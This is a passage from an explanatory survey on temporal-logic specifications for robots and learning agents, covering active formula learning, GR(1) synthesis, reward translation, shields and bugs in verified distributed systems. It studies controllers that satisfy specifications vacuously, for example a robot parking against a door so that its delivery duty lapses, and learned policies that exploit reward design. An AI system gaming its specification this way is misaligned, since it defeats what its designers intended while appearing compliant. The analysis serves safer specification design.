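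A program can choose runs itself and ask whether they are acceptable, as PICK does, instead of waiting for someone to supply the right bad run. The program in Roy and Huang's *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) keeps a list of all formulas up to a certain size that fit the labels so far. It finds a trace that satisfies one formula but not another, asks a teacher whether the trace is acceptable, and deletes every formula that the answer contradicts. It identified all 36 target formulas in every trial, using an average of 16 labels when any trace was possible and 12 or 13 in simulated environments. The largest searches began with about 5 million formulas.

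The guarantee covers only the environment in which the questions were asked. In a simulated taxi, "reach the destination with the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then reach the destination with them" agree on every possible run, because the simulator allows no delivery without a pickup. Labeling runs therefore cannot distinguish the two specifications, although they could differ in another environment.

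Random testing is a poor substitute for choosing the questions. A faster version of the program, which compared only three rival formulas at a time, ended with a wrong formula in 135 of 320 trials in the simulated environments. Checking each wrong formula on up to 300 random runs exposed only 21 of them. The others disagreed with the target formula on at most 0.2% of random runs, so a formula that was wrong only about a rare hazard could easily pass.

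Roy and Huang also combine examples with language. After seeing a run, the teacher can answer a question such as "Is something required missing?" and then state a requirement, such as that a delivery must follow every pickup. The program can use the answer either to change the order in which it compares formulas or to narrow the search. Narrowing the search with correct hints saved about two labels per target. With deliberately wrong hints, the share of runs that found the target fell to between 54% and 74%. Some of these failures were trivial, but saving two labels is a small benefit for that risk. Wrong hints did not cause this drop when they changed only the order. The researchers assumed that someone had already translated the teacher's words into a correct formula, so their results don't account for language models' translation errors.

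An earlier system, which Gavran and colleagues published in 2020, generates candidate formulas from one example run and an English description, then asks the user about behaviours that some candidates allow and others forbid. Roy and Huang note that its limited set of candidates may not include the right formula.

In all of Roy and Huang's experiments, the teacher was a program that knew the target formula and never mislabelled a trace. A person who labels 95% of traces correctly would get all 16 right only 44% of the time, and a single wrong label permanently removes the correct formula from the list. PICK's two-vote rule makes that removal less likely but requires more questions. People could also check the final formula by reading it, but they tend to approve faulty ones.

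## How can a robot controller satisfy its specification and still fail at its task?

Software can compute a robot's controller from a formula. Engineers call this *reactive synthesis* when the controller has to respond to events outside its control, such as people opening doors. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) describes a method that starts from a model of the robot, a class of admissible environments and a task, such as search and rescue, written in a fragment of LTL. It produces a controller that achieves the task in every admissible environment. But achieving the task here means satisfying the formula, and a controller can do that in ways the formula's author never considered.

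### The robot that parks against the door

Much of this work uses a restricted form of LTL called GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", because synthesis from unrestricted LTL can take an impractically long time. A GR(1) specification is an implication from assumptions about the environment to guarantees about the system. Each side can contain starting conditions, rules for every step (G) and conditions that must come true again and again (G F). With only the recurring conditions, it looks like this:

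(G F a₁ ∧ … ∧ G F aₘ) → (G F g₁ ∧ … ∧ G F gₙ)

The software treats synthesis as a game between the environment and the controller. At each step the environment chooses the inputs, such as whether a door opens, and the controller responds. The controller wins if the implication holds over the whole infinite run. If some strategy wins whatever the environment does, the specification is realizable, and the software turns that strategy into a controller.

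Suppose a hospital robot delivers supplies to a ward whose door opens outwards into the corridor. Only the staff can open the door, so no controller could promise deliveries without assuming that they do. The author writes "if the door opens again and again, deliver again and again":

G F open → G F deliver

The door can't open while the robot is standing against it.

| Run | G F open | G F deliver | Specification |
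|---|---|---|---|
| The door opens every day, and the robot delivers every day | true | true | satisfied |
| The door opens every day, and the robot stays on its charger | true | false | violated |
| The robot delivers twice, then parks against the door for good | false | false | satisfied |
| The door jams for good, and the robot waits nearby | false | false | satisfied |

The parked robot satisfies the specification by making the specification's assumption false. The person who wrote the specification meant to forbid this, so the specification is too weak. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a football coach promising the team's owners a win as long as no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring a player.

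GR(1) tools rule out some of these tricks. They require the controller to follow its every-step rules for as long as the environment follows its own, so the robot can't run someone over on its way to the door. Bloem and colleagues show the limits of this protection with a system that receives requests. The specification assumes that requests keep coming and that nobody repeats a request before it has been granted. A system that never grants anything therefore stops the requests and breaks the first assumption. GR(1) tools reject this behaviour if the system must grant each request at the next step, but accept it if the grant only has to come eventually.

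Synthesis tools do produce such controllers. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) describe a small maze in which two robots must repeatedly pass through the same narrow gap. They used the tool slugs to synthesize a controller for one robot, assuming that the other would keep visiting its own two goals. The resulting controller moves the first robot into the gap or onto one of the other robot's goals and keeps it there forever.

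Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, built a Lego forklift to carry cargo between stations. An early specification assumed that the station sensor's reading doesn't change while the forklift is stopped, and that driving forward eventually takes the forklift out of a station. The synthesized controller drove forward and, if the forklift was still in the station one step later, stopped permanently. Under the first assumption, the sensor reading then couldn't change, so the second assumption failed and the specification no longer required the forklift to deliver cargo. Maoz and Ringert found the cause by having their tool label each transition with its purpose, such as preventing the environment from meeting an assumption. That controller had 80 states, but later ones had around 3,000, too many to inspect by hand.

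### Well-separated specifications

A specification is *well separated* if no controller can force the environment to break the specification's assumptions. Maoz and Ringert test for this by replacing all the guarantees with a single impossible goal and checking whether a controller can still satisfy the specification. Since it can't reach the goal, it can succeed only by forcing the environment to break an assumption. In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (2016), they evaluated their tools on 79 specifications and found that many were not well separated. The tools also identify a minimal set of assumptions responsible for the problem.

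The fault can arise from a reasonable attempt to fix something else. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, synthesized controllers for a simulated robot that fetches butter and bread from a kitchen. Any of its actions can fail, so they first assumed, for each action:

G F (attempt → X success)

The robot also had to log each failed move. No move is under way during the logging step, so the implication is true at that step. The environment could therefore make every move fail without breaking the assumption, and the specification was unrealizable. The natural repair is a flag, "pending", that becomes true at the first attempt and stays true until the action succeeds:

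G F (pending → X success)

This made the specification realizable, but it also let the controller satisfy the specification without completing the delivery. If a move fails and the robot never tries to move again, the flag stays true and the move can't succeed. The assumption is then false, so the robot no longer has to deliver. In all 44 trials, the synthesized controller contained a loop from which it could never finish the delivery. In one of these loops, the robot repeats its "place item" action forever. Conner and colleagues also tried adding a guarantee that the robot keeps retrying, but it had no effect on the controller, because the new guarantee also doesn't apply when the assumption is false.

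Failing the well-separation test doesn't always mean that the controller will misbehave. The test leaves out the robot's own rules, including a ban on picking up a second item while carrying one. It therefore included states in which the robot held two items. Those states broke an assumption, so the test flagged specifications whose controllers worked well. Conner and colleagues rewrote the assumption to apply to the next state instead of the current one and repeated the test on seven specifications. Five passed, and the two that still failed were the ones whose assumption about success depended on the pending flag. The rewrite didn't change any of the seven controllers.

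### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair is to rewrite the assumption. The hospital could assume G F (open ∨ blocked), where "blocked" means the robot is against the door. Parking there now makes the assumption true, so the robot still has to deliver. If it waits elsewhere, the door has to open eventually. Maoz and Ringert fixed the forklift in much the same way, by adding an exception for when the forklift stops. Such a repair adds no run-time overhead, but someone has to find the problem first.

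A stricter policy is to accept only assumptions that the environment can meet whatever the robot does. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) sets this as a condition on assumptions, and *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) includes it in the definition of the problem. This policy rules out G F open, because the robot can block the door, but allows the revised version. Bloem and colleagues call a similar condition "rather strong", since many useful assumptions depend on some cooperation from the system.

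Majumdar and colleagues change the synthesis algorithm instead. Their version accepts a strategy only if the environment could still meet its recurring assumptions from every point the run can reach. An engineer can't add this condition to the specification, because an LTL formula can describe only what happens in a run, not what could still happen. On one set of mazes, the new algorithm took about ten times as long as the usual one. In the smallest maze, its controller had 46 states instead of 10. Much of that increase comes from doing the task, since the usual algorithm needed 35 states when the researchers changed the maze so that blocking was impossible.

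The new algorithm also assumes that the other robot is flexible. If that robot has to go back and recharge before heading to its goal, the controller may leave the path to the goal open but not the path to the charger. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) presents another method for synthesizing controllers that don't prevent the environment from meeting the assumptions made about it, even when they could.

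Conner and colleagues check the finished controller instead of changing the algorithm. Their software looks for loops with no path to the goal and does not install a controller that has one. The check is fast and caught all 44 faulty controllers. But it accepts a loop that has an exit towards the goal, even though the robot might never take that exit.

### Guarantees that never come due

Blocking the door is one way to get *vacuous satisfaction*, in which a conditional specification is met only because its condition never comes true. This can also happen without the robot causing it. If the door jams on its own, the robot satisfies the specification whatever it does about deliveries, so passing a check on that run is no evidence that it would deliver if the door worked. Individual formulas can be vacuous too, meaning that removing them changes nothing. Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent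 Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, found that such formulas are common. A redundant formula may be harmless, but it may also be a rule that its author thought was restricting the system.

Recurring goals also have no deadlines. A robot that doubles the wait between deliveries each time, from one day to two, then four, then eight, satisfies G F deliver, although patients would soon be waiting months for supplies. G F deliver is a liveness property, so a monitor could never report a violation. If the ward needs supplies every hour, the specification has to include a time limit.

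Authors often add exceptions to such goals to make them achievable. The forklift's main goal was to drop cargo, or have its emergency switch pressed, or meet a low obstacle, again and again. A forklift that keeps meeting low obstacles therefore never has to deliver. Conner and colleagues recommend a similar form for robots whose actions can fail:

G F (goal ∨ an attempt fails)

This formula avoids the pending flag and needs no assumption about success. If only finitely many attempts fail, the robot must reach its goal. But if one attempt fails every week forever, the robot can satisfy the formula without ever reaching its goal, even if all its other actions succeed. The quadcopter's goal was to reach either "finished" or "failed", so the check on its controller showed that the mission could end, not that it could succeed.

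### When no controller can do the task

Unrealizable specifications are safer in one respect, because the software produces no controller at all, but finding out why is difficult. Suppose someone tells a hospital robot to visit every ward and never enter the east corridor, but one ward opens only onto that corridor. If the software correctly reports that the specification is unrealizable and nothing more, the user still doesn't know which instructions conflict.

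Raman, Lignos and colleagues (2013), in *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, built a system that takes instructions in ordinary language and synthesizes a controller if one exists. Otherwise it gives the user an easily understood explanation, and the user can work with the system to narrow down the cause and get the controller they wanted. They demonstrated it with a robot assistant in a hospital and described it as among the first systems to give users this kind of feedback. *Why Can't You Do That HAL?* later applied a related idea to planning, using simplified versions of a problem to produce short reasons why the original has no solution.

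Engineers can get a more detailed answer from a *counter-strategy*, which is a way for the environment to defeat every possible controller, but it can be hard to use. When Maoz and Ringert added a signal to confirm that the forklift had finished lifting, the specification became unrealizable, and the counter-strategy had 3,735 states. The program that should have let them explore it was too large to compile, so they worked through the text output by hand. They found that the environment could confirm the same lift twice, with the first signal recording the cargo as loaded and the second as unloaded.

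Software can also propose a repair. In an example from *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013), a system must issue valid grants repeatedly, but the environment can prevent this by keeping an input permanently on. The method adds the assumption that the environment won't do so. *Symbolic Repairs for GR(1) Specifications*, by Maoz and Ringert, describes two more algorithms that infer missing assumptions. Adding such an assumption makes a controller possible, but if the input can get stuck on in practice, the designer gets a controller that may fail instead of an error message.

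### When the robot's picture of the world is wrong

Maoz and Ringert's forklift also shows that guarantees can fail because of the assumptions behind them, even when the formulas for the guarantees are right. One early assumption was that the path is clear after the robot turns. In a corner of the room, turning 90 degrees left the forklift facing another wall, and it stopped. Maoz and Ringert changed the assumption so that turning would *eventually* clear the path. The forklift then turned once and waited for the obstacle to go away.

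Sensor errors caused worse failures. The station sensor once reported a station where there was none, so the forklift stopped to drop its cargo. The next reading correctly showed no station. This broke the assumption that the reading stays the same while the forklift is stopped, and the forklift stayed stopped forever. In another case, an obstacle was at the limit of the distance sensor's range, so the sensor kept detecting it and losing it. The specification assumed at most two low obstacles between stations. When the repeated detections pushed the count above two, the forklift drove forward and no longer stopped for obstacles, although its first requirement was not to run into any.

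These failures have the same logical cause as the parked robot. Once an assumption is false, the implication is true whatever the controller does, so the specification doesn't require sensible behaviour in that case. Bloem and colleagues imagine an air traffic system designed for fewer than 100 planes that stops serving every plane when there are 100 or more. Ehlers and Topcu developed a way to synthesize controllers that tolerate a limited number of broken assumptions if they have time to recover in between. Their method would help with an occasional bad reading, but not with a sensor that is always wrong.

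A model can also leave out too much detail. In the forklift's first version, a two-second delay at each step gave it time to finish lifting or turning. When Maoz and Ringert ran the same controller without the delay, the forklift drove over cargo it was supposed to have lifted. It also began to drop cargo at a station, left before the fork was down, and then tried to get away from the cargo because it had detected it as an obstacle.

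The simplest kitchen model that Conner and colleagues used has no doors on the fridge or pantry, so the controller based on it never opens them. In a kitchen with a closed fridge, every attempt to take the butter would fail, and the robot would presumably log the failure and try again. Repeating this forever satisfies the specification under the goal formula they recommend. Their more detailed model includes the doors, and its controller opens them first.

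Even with a detailed model, a controller depends on accurate reports from the robot's software. Conner and colleagues state that synthesis ensures the right response to whatever outcome the software reports, but not that the report is true. Their drone's controller allows for false reports of failure in two cases. If the software reports that the drone failed to take off or to return home, the controller prompts a human operator, who can confirm that the drone is actually in the air or at the start of its route.

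### Carrying out the wrong instruction

Robots that take spoken or written instructions must first translate them into a specification. Newer systems do this with language models, which produce a formula or a list of goals, and a planner then carries out whatever it receives. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) aims to do the translation on the machine itself, without a network connection and without asking the user to clarify. The user may therefore discover a mistranslation only from what the machine does.

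In *TESS* (2026), a language model translates instructions for household tasks into goal conditions, and a search then looks for a plan that meets them. With a GPT model, 96.0% of the translations were correct. For the instruction "Move bag-514 so it sits on shoe rack-512", the model used the relation "sitting_on", which was the wrong one for a bag on a rack. After an error like this, the planner may find no plan, or it may find one that meets the translated goal but not the intended one. The second outcome is harder to notice because the planner reports success.

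Errors in the simulation module of *TESS* hurt its performance more than translation errors did. Replacing the module's output with correct results raised the success rate by 10.5%, while replacing the translations with correct ones raised it by 2.0%. The relative gains could easily be different for longer or vaguer instructions.

The robot must also find the right object. Choosing the wrong one gives the planner a different task, as does getting the order of events wrong. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes an LTL formula that identifies objects by their spatial relations to one another. Vision models then find candidates, and a separate step chooses among them and marks the result on a 3D map for the planner. Because these steps are separate, people can inspect each result before the next step uses it.

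In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robots that handle objects over many steps, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn that such errors can stay hidden until much later. A robot that picks up bleach instead of vinegar can carry, open and measure it exactly as planned, and nothing looks wrong until the robot pours the bleach into the salad dressing.

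## What is lost when a temporal specification becomes a reward?

Planning and synthesis need a model of the robot's surroundings, and often nobody has one. A reinforcement learning agent instead learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward after each step and learns to collect as much as it can. A temporal formula doesn't supply these numbers, because it is either true or false of a whole run, so someone has to translate the formula into a reward. This second translation can introduce errors even if the formula is exactly right, because the policy that earns the most reward may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

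### From formula to reward

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Software turns the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the run step by step and keeps track of progress.
2. The automaton runs alongside the environment, so the agent's situation at each moment includes the automaton's state.
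3. The designer attaches rewards to certain steps, such as those on which the automaton reaches an accepting state.
4. A standard learning algorithm finds a policy that maximises the total reward.

The automaton matters because an ordinary reward depends only on the current step. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that goes once and then stays at home forever has the same long-run average reward as a car that never goes, since both spend almost all their time at home, so no reward based on single steps can separate them. An automaton with three states (no visits, one visit, more than one) solves the problem, because the designer can give a reward of 1 for every step spent in the one-visit state.

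A machine of this kind that outputs a reward is called a *reward machine*. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, show that these machines can express loops, sequences and conditions, and that an agent with access to the machine's structure can learn from less experience. People can write reward machines directly or derive them from formulas.

For STL, designers can use the robustness score as the reward, which measures how close the agent came to satisfying the formula as well as whether it did. But the policy with the highest average robustness may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Suppose a robot must stay more than 2 metres from people. One policy always keeps it 2.1 metres away, for a score of 0.1. Another keeps it 5 metres away in nine runs out of ten but lets it come as close as 1 metre in the tenth, for an average score of 2.6. The agent learns the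 second policy, which breaks the rule in 10% of runs.

### A fast route and a slow one

Most learning algorithms *discount* later rewards by multiplying a reward received at step k by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. This keeps the total finite on an endless run. For the formula F goal ("eventually reach the goal"), the obvious reward is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an agent can choose between two routes. The fast one reaches the goal in 1 step with probability 0.9 and otherwise traps the agent forever. The slow one always reaches the goal, in 20 steps. The slow route is better under the formula, which doesn't include speed.

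| Discount factor | Score of the fast route | Score of the slow route | Route the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.818 | fast |
| 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.980 | slow |

The order of the two routes changes at a discount factor of about 0.9945. If the slow, reliable route took 200 steps instead of 20, the order would change at about 0.9995, and even 0.999 would be too low. A designer who doesn't know how long the reliable route takes can't tell which discount factor is high enough.

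Changing the reward doesn't solve the problem either. A larger reward for arriving multiplies both scores equally, so the agent's choice doesn't change. With a discount of 0.99, a penalty of 1 for falling into the trap lowers the fast route's score to 0.792, and the agent now prefers the 20-step route. But if that route took 30 steps, it would score 0.740 and the agent would choose the fast one again.

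Alur and colleagues prove that this limit is general. For any discounted reward machine, there are transition probabilities under which the highest-scoring policy is not the one most likely to reach the goal. In their proof, the reliable route always reaches the goal, but so slowly that discounting removes most of its reward. The same argument works for safety formulas, and it applies even if the reward depends on the agent's entire history.

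Averaging the reward over an endless run avoids the problem for simple formulas. If the agent earns 1 for every step after it arrives, the fast route averages 0.9 and the slow one averages 1, however long the journey takes. But averaging introduces a different error for formulas that require something to keep happening.

### Rewards that count how often

The formula G F g requires g to happen infinitely often but not at any particular rate. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, compare a policy that always makes progress every ten steps with one that makes progress either at every step or never, with equal probability. The first is better under the formula. But if each instance of progress earns a reward of 1, the first averages 0.1 per step and the second 0.5.

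Hahn and colleagues also found an error in an earlier method, which took its rewards from a *Rabin automaton*. Such an automaton can accept a run in several ways, and the method rewarded only one of them. In their example, a robot starts in one corner of a two-by-two grid. It may settle in either neighbouring cell, but it must never enter the opposite corner. Each move is equally likely to take it to the other cell in its row or the other cell in its column. The robot can succeed every time by moving once and then staying put. But only one of the two permitted cells is rewarded, so a robot that lands in the other has a reason to move again. Half the time, that move takes it into the forbidden corner. As a result, it succeeds in only two thirds of runs.

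Their own method uses a different type of automaton, in which a run succeeds if *accepting* steps keep recurring. At each accepting step, there is a small probability, 1 − ζ, that the run ends and the agent receives its reward. A run with endless accepting steps eventually earns the reward, however rare those steps are, while a run with only k of them earns it with probability 1 − ζ^k. ζ has to be close to 1. A run that has 20 accepting steps but ultimately fails still earns the reward 88% of the time if ζ is 0.9, compared with 2% if ζ is 0.999.

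Hahn and colleagues saw this effect in a test where one path had many accepting steps but a bad end, and the other had accepting steps only at its end. With a low ζ, the learner rated the two paths as equally good after 20,000 training episodes and satisfied the formula half the time. With ζ close enough to 1, it always chose the right path. In theory, the right path scores higher at any ζ in this test, but at low ζ the difference was too small for the learner to estimate reliably.

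### Why no fixed amount of practice is enough

The two-route error would occur even if the agent knew every probability in its environment. Having to learn those probabilities creates a separate difficulty, which a better reward doesn't remove.

The usual standard for a learning algorithm is *PAC* ("probably approximately correct"). It requires the algorithm to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a limited number of samples. The limit may depend on the size of the environment and the desired precision, but not on the environment's unknown transition probabilities. Algorithms for discounted rewards can meet this standard. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that algorithms for an LTL formula can meet it only if the formula is *finitary*, which means that some fixed number of steps is always enough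 to determine whether it is true.

The proof relies on pairs of environments that an agent can't tell apart. In one example, an agent is in a room with two buttons and must eventually reach the hall. One button opens a door to the hall with probability p each time the agent presses it, and the other opens a door to a pit with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. In the second environment, the buttons are swapped. An agent that keeps pressing the correct button reaches the hall with certainty, however small p is. But until a door opens, the agent has no evidence about which button is correct and can only guess.

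The chance that no door opens in N presses is (1 − p)^N. The agent therefore needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) presses to choose correctly with probability 1 − δ. For 90% reliability, that is about 160 presses if p is 0.01, but about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The agent doesn't know p, so no number of presses fixed in advance is enough.

Yang and colleagues extend this to every formula that isn't finitary. For any such formula, they find a stretch of behaviour that can repeat indefinitely without settling whether the formula is satisfied. They use it to label the room so that satisfying the formula means reaching the hall. They also ran existing learning algorithms on the two-button problem. As p fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples needed for 90% reliability rose steeply.

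In concurrent work, Alur and colleagues proved the impossibility result for safety formulas. Suppose one action is perfectly safe and another causes an accident once in a million steps. Over an endless run, an agent that keeps choosing the second will certainly have an accident, so its chance of satisfying "always safe" is 0, compared with 1 for an agent that keeps choosing the first. Over a thousand steps, its chance of an accident is only about 0.1%. The impossibility therefore depends on taking "always" to mean forever, which is often stricter than what people need from a machine they will use for ten years.

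### Learning in the limit

An algorithm can still approach the best policy if its training time is unlimited. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) combines rewards and discount factors so that the learner converges to a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. Alur and colleagues point out that this works only if the discount factor is close enough to 1, and how close depends on the unknown transition probabilities. The method by Hahn and colleagues has the same limitation for its parameter ζ when no policy can satisfy the formula with certainty.

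Alur and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could learn every LTL formula in the limit without such information. Le and colleagues showed that one can. They translate the formula into a reward machine that tracks the environment's states and actions as well as the formula's propositions. They then maximise the average reward by solving a series of discounted problems with discount factors ever closer to 1.

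*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) avoids rewards and works directly with the probability of reaching a goal. At each stage k, its algorithm assumes that no possible transition has a probability below 1/2^k, gathers enough samples for that assumption, and computes a policy. Eventually the assumption holds and the remaining error is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. With probability 1, the algorithm returns only optimal policies from some stage onwards.

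However, the agent can't tell when it has reached that stage. Palasamudram and colleagues prove a minimum size for the gap, but for an environment with 10 states, 2 actions and probabilities in tenths, it is only about 10⁻⁵⁸, which would take 193 stages to reach. In their experiments on nine standard benchmarks, the policies typically settled much sooner, by stage 2. But on the benchmark they describe in detail, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the policy's success began to close only around stage 16, long after the policy was already good.

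### What the guarantees require

An agent can have a finite-sample guarantee for non-finitary formulas if someone tells it the right fact about the environment. In the button example, suppose the agent knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01. If it presses a button 500 times and nothing happens, it can be more than 99% confident that the button does nothing.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) reviews the information that earlier algorithms of this kind required. The table combines its examples with others from Palasamudram and colleagues and from Yang and colleagues.

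| What someone must know in advance | What the algorithm can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Which transitions are possible | A nearly optimal policy after finitely many samples |
| The smallest nonzero transition probability | The same |
| How long the environment takes to settle into its long-run behaviour | The same |
| Nothing, but the formula is finitary | The same |
| Nothing, for any LTL formula | An optimal policy in the limit, with no known stopping point |

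The designer of a simulator may be able to look these facts up. But probably no one could know the smallest transition probability in a real hospital, where rare events are often the ones that matter for safety.

The proof by Yang and colleagues also covers learning with a simulator that can start from any state, so such a simulator is not enough by itself. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives nearly optimal sample counts for learning with such a simulator when the requirement is that something must keep happening, but these counts depend on structural features of the environment. The paper leaves a more general class of formulas, which includes all of LTL, for future work.

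### Changing the formula instead

Another option is to give the formula a deadline, which makes it finitary. But the deadline can change which policy is best. If the agent has 20 steps to reach the goal, the slow route always succeeds, but if it has only 10, the slow route always fails and the fast one is correct. A deadline chosen to make learning easier can therefore make the specification too strong.

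Discounted logics build a preference for early success into the formula's meaning. In one version, geometric LTL, each temporal operator has a random time limit. If the limit on F goal has a 99% chance of not expiring at each step, the fast route satisfies the formula with probability 0.891 and the slow route with 0.818. These are the scores from the two-route table, so the reward now matches the formula exactly, but only because the formula's meaning has changed to favor the less reliable route.

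Discounting keeps small errors in the estimated probabilities from having large effects. According to *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023), this allows PAC learning without extra assumptions about the environment. Discounting is reasonable if people care about delay and can say how much. If they wrote "eventually" because any arrival time would do, discounting introduces a translation error.

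### Shields

A learning agent may also do dangerous things while it explores. A *shield* checks each action the agent selects and replaces it if it is unsafe. *RECREG* (2026) explains that this works for safety formulas because an automaton can detect any violation as it happens. In the two-route example, a shield with information about the fast route's 10% risk could block that route and leave only the slow one, whatever the discount factor.

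*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training with and without a shield in a simulated world where the agent can slip into lava. Shielded agents earned high rewards early in training, with few violations. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept violating the safety rule throughout training, which someone looking only at its reward could easily have missed.

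Shields depend on the formula and on a model of the environment. If the formula is too weak, like the warehouse formula without "always", the shield allows the dangerous behaviour that the formula permits. If the formula is right but the model is wrong, the shield may allow an action it should block.

Shields are also harder to design when some risk is unavoidable. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a classical shield blocks any action that could later lead to a bad state, even with a tiny probability. In many environments, that rules out almost every action. A common alternative allows actions that add only a little risk, but the risks accumulate. If each action carries a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of disaster over 100 actions is about 63%. Heck and colleagues show that these more permissive shields don't guarantee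 any overall level of safety.

Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can keep the total risk within a set limit and still allow every policy that respects the limit. Suppose the limit is 50%, and the agent is sent left or right with equal probability. On each side it can take a safe action or a disastrous one. A policy that takes the disastrous action on only one side stays within the limit. But a shield that allows every such policy must allow the disastrous action on both sides, so it also allows a policy that always ends in disaster. When the agent is on the left, the shield can't observe what it would have done on the right, so to keep the limit it has to forbid at least one acceptable policy. Heck and colleagues construct shields that keep the guarantee while allowing as much as possible, but these may need a very large record of past situations.

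Other recent work tries to reduce the need for a complete model:

- *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the probabilities relevant to safety and allows for uncertainty in them. Its shield keeps the agent safe with high confidence during learning and afterwards, and becomes less restrictive as the model improves.
- *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield as new data arrive. The agent sometimes has to explore actions that the shield would block, so better data can come at the cost of safety.
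- *ProSh* (2025) does without an explicit model, but its guarantee depends on how accurately a learned component estimates risk. Its theory covers only environments without randomness.
- Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, start from a method that checks only one or a few steps ahead. They train a component to estimate whether a whole sequence of actions will finish safely. In simulated navigation tasks, training was considerably safer than with the step-by-step method, and the agent did equally well at the task.

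## Which verified systems turned out to have a wrong specification?

Researchers built most of the robots and agents described so far in order to study specifications. Verified software that people rely on, or that experts spent years proving correct, gives a harder test. Some of it has failed anyway. A failure in a verified system doesn't show that its specification was wrong, though, because there are at least four possible causes. For the warehouse robot, they might look like this:

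- The specification is wrong, for instance because the formula lacks an "always".
- An environment assumption is false. The formula is right, but the proof takes a dry floor for granted and someone has spilled oil.
- Code outside the proof has a fault. The proof covers the controller but not the small program that passes its commands to the motors.
- The proof tool has a fault, so it reports a proof that doesn't exist.

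The causes can overlap. For example, a fault in the motor program also violates the proof's assumption that a stop command stops the robot. Asking what needs repair helps identify the cause. If correcting the motor program is enough, the specification was not at fault.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of its data on several servers. IronFleet and Verdi should look to users like a single server that handles one request at a time, a property called *linearizability*. Chapar's guarantee is weaker, requiring only that nobody sees an effect without its cause, such as a reply without the question.

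The table sorts the 16 bugs by cause. Fonseca and colleagues count 11 bugs in the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. One of the 11 is a memory overflow in a function that came from verified code, so the table lists it as a false assumption.

| Cause | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong specification | 2 | Servers could carry out one request twice without violating the specification |
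| False environment assumption | 1 | A verified function ran out of stack memory when one server was more than 500,000 requests behind |
| Fault in code outside the proof | 10 | Servers erased their old backup before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Fault in the proof tool | 3 | A build program reported success after the prover had crashed |

Neither specification error made the running servers misbehave, but each would have let a faulty system pass.

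IronFleet's specification did not require the servers to carry out each request exactly once. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and clients resend requests when they get no answer, so servers need to recognise duplicates. Otherwise one request to add £100 to an account may add £200. IronFleet's code did recognise duplicates, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled this check by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allowed a single operation on IronFleet's sample counter to leave it at any value.

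IronFleet's developers confirmed the omission but did not consider it a bug. They had known about it, their understanding of linearizability didn't include a guarantee against duplicates, and the application on top could remove duplicates itself. They added a comment to the code explaining this. If they intended to leave the guarantee out, the specification has no translation error. An engineer who built a payment system on IronFleet and expected the usual guarantee could still end up with duplicate payments.

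The error in Chapar is harder to dispute. In a sample program, one user uploads a photo and then a post that reads "Uploaded". A second user reads the post and, if it reads "Uploaded", looks for the photo. The program should report an error if the photo is missing, but it checked whether the post was empty instead. Since the program had just confirmed that the post read "Uploaded", this check could never fail and so could not reveal a missing photo.

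The tool faults were few but alarming. IronFleet's package included a prover that could not start because some of its files were for the wrong type of processor. The program that ran the prover read only the first line of the results and missed the later crash message, so it reported that any program was correct, even one that asserted "false". Both faults were outside the part of the tool that checks proofs, and the developers fixed them.

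### The dispute over libcrux

Cryptography is a demanding test of translation because a program has to match a published standard exactly. Barbosa, Bhargavan and colleagues explain in *Formal Specifications for Certifiable Cryptography* that standards bodies typically write in semi-formal English with formulas and pseudocode, which often doesn't suit formal proof. Someone first has to rewrite the standard as a formal specification.

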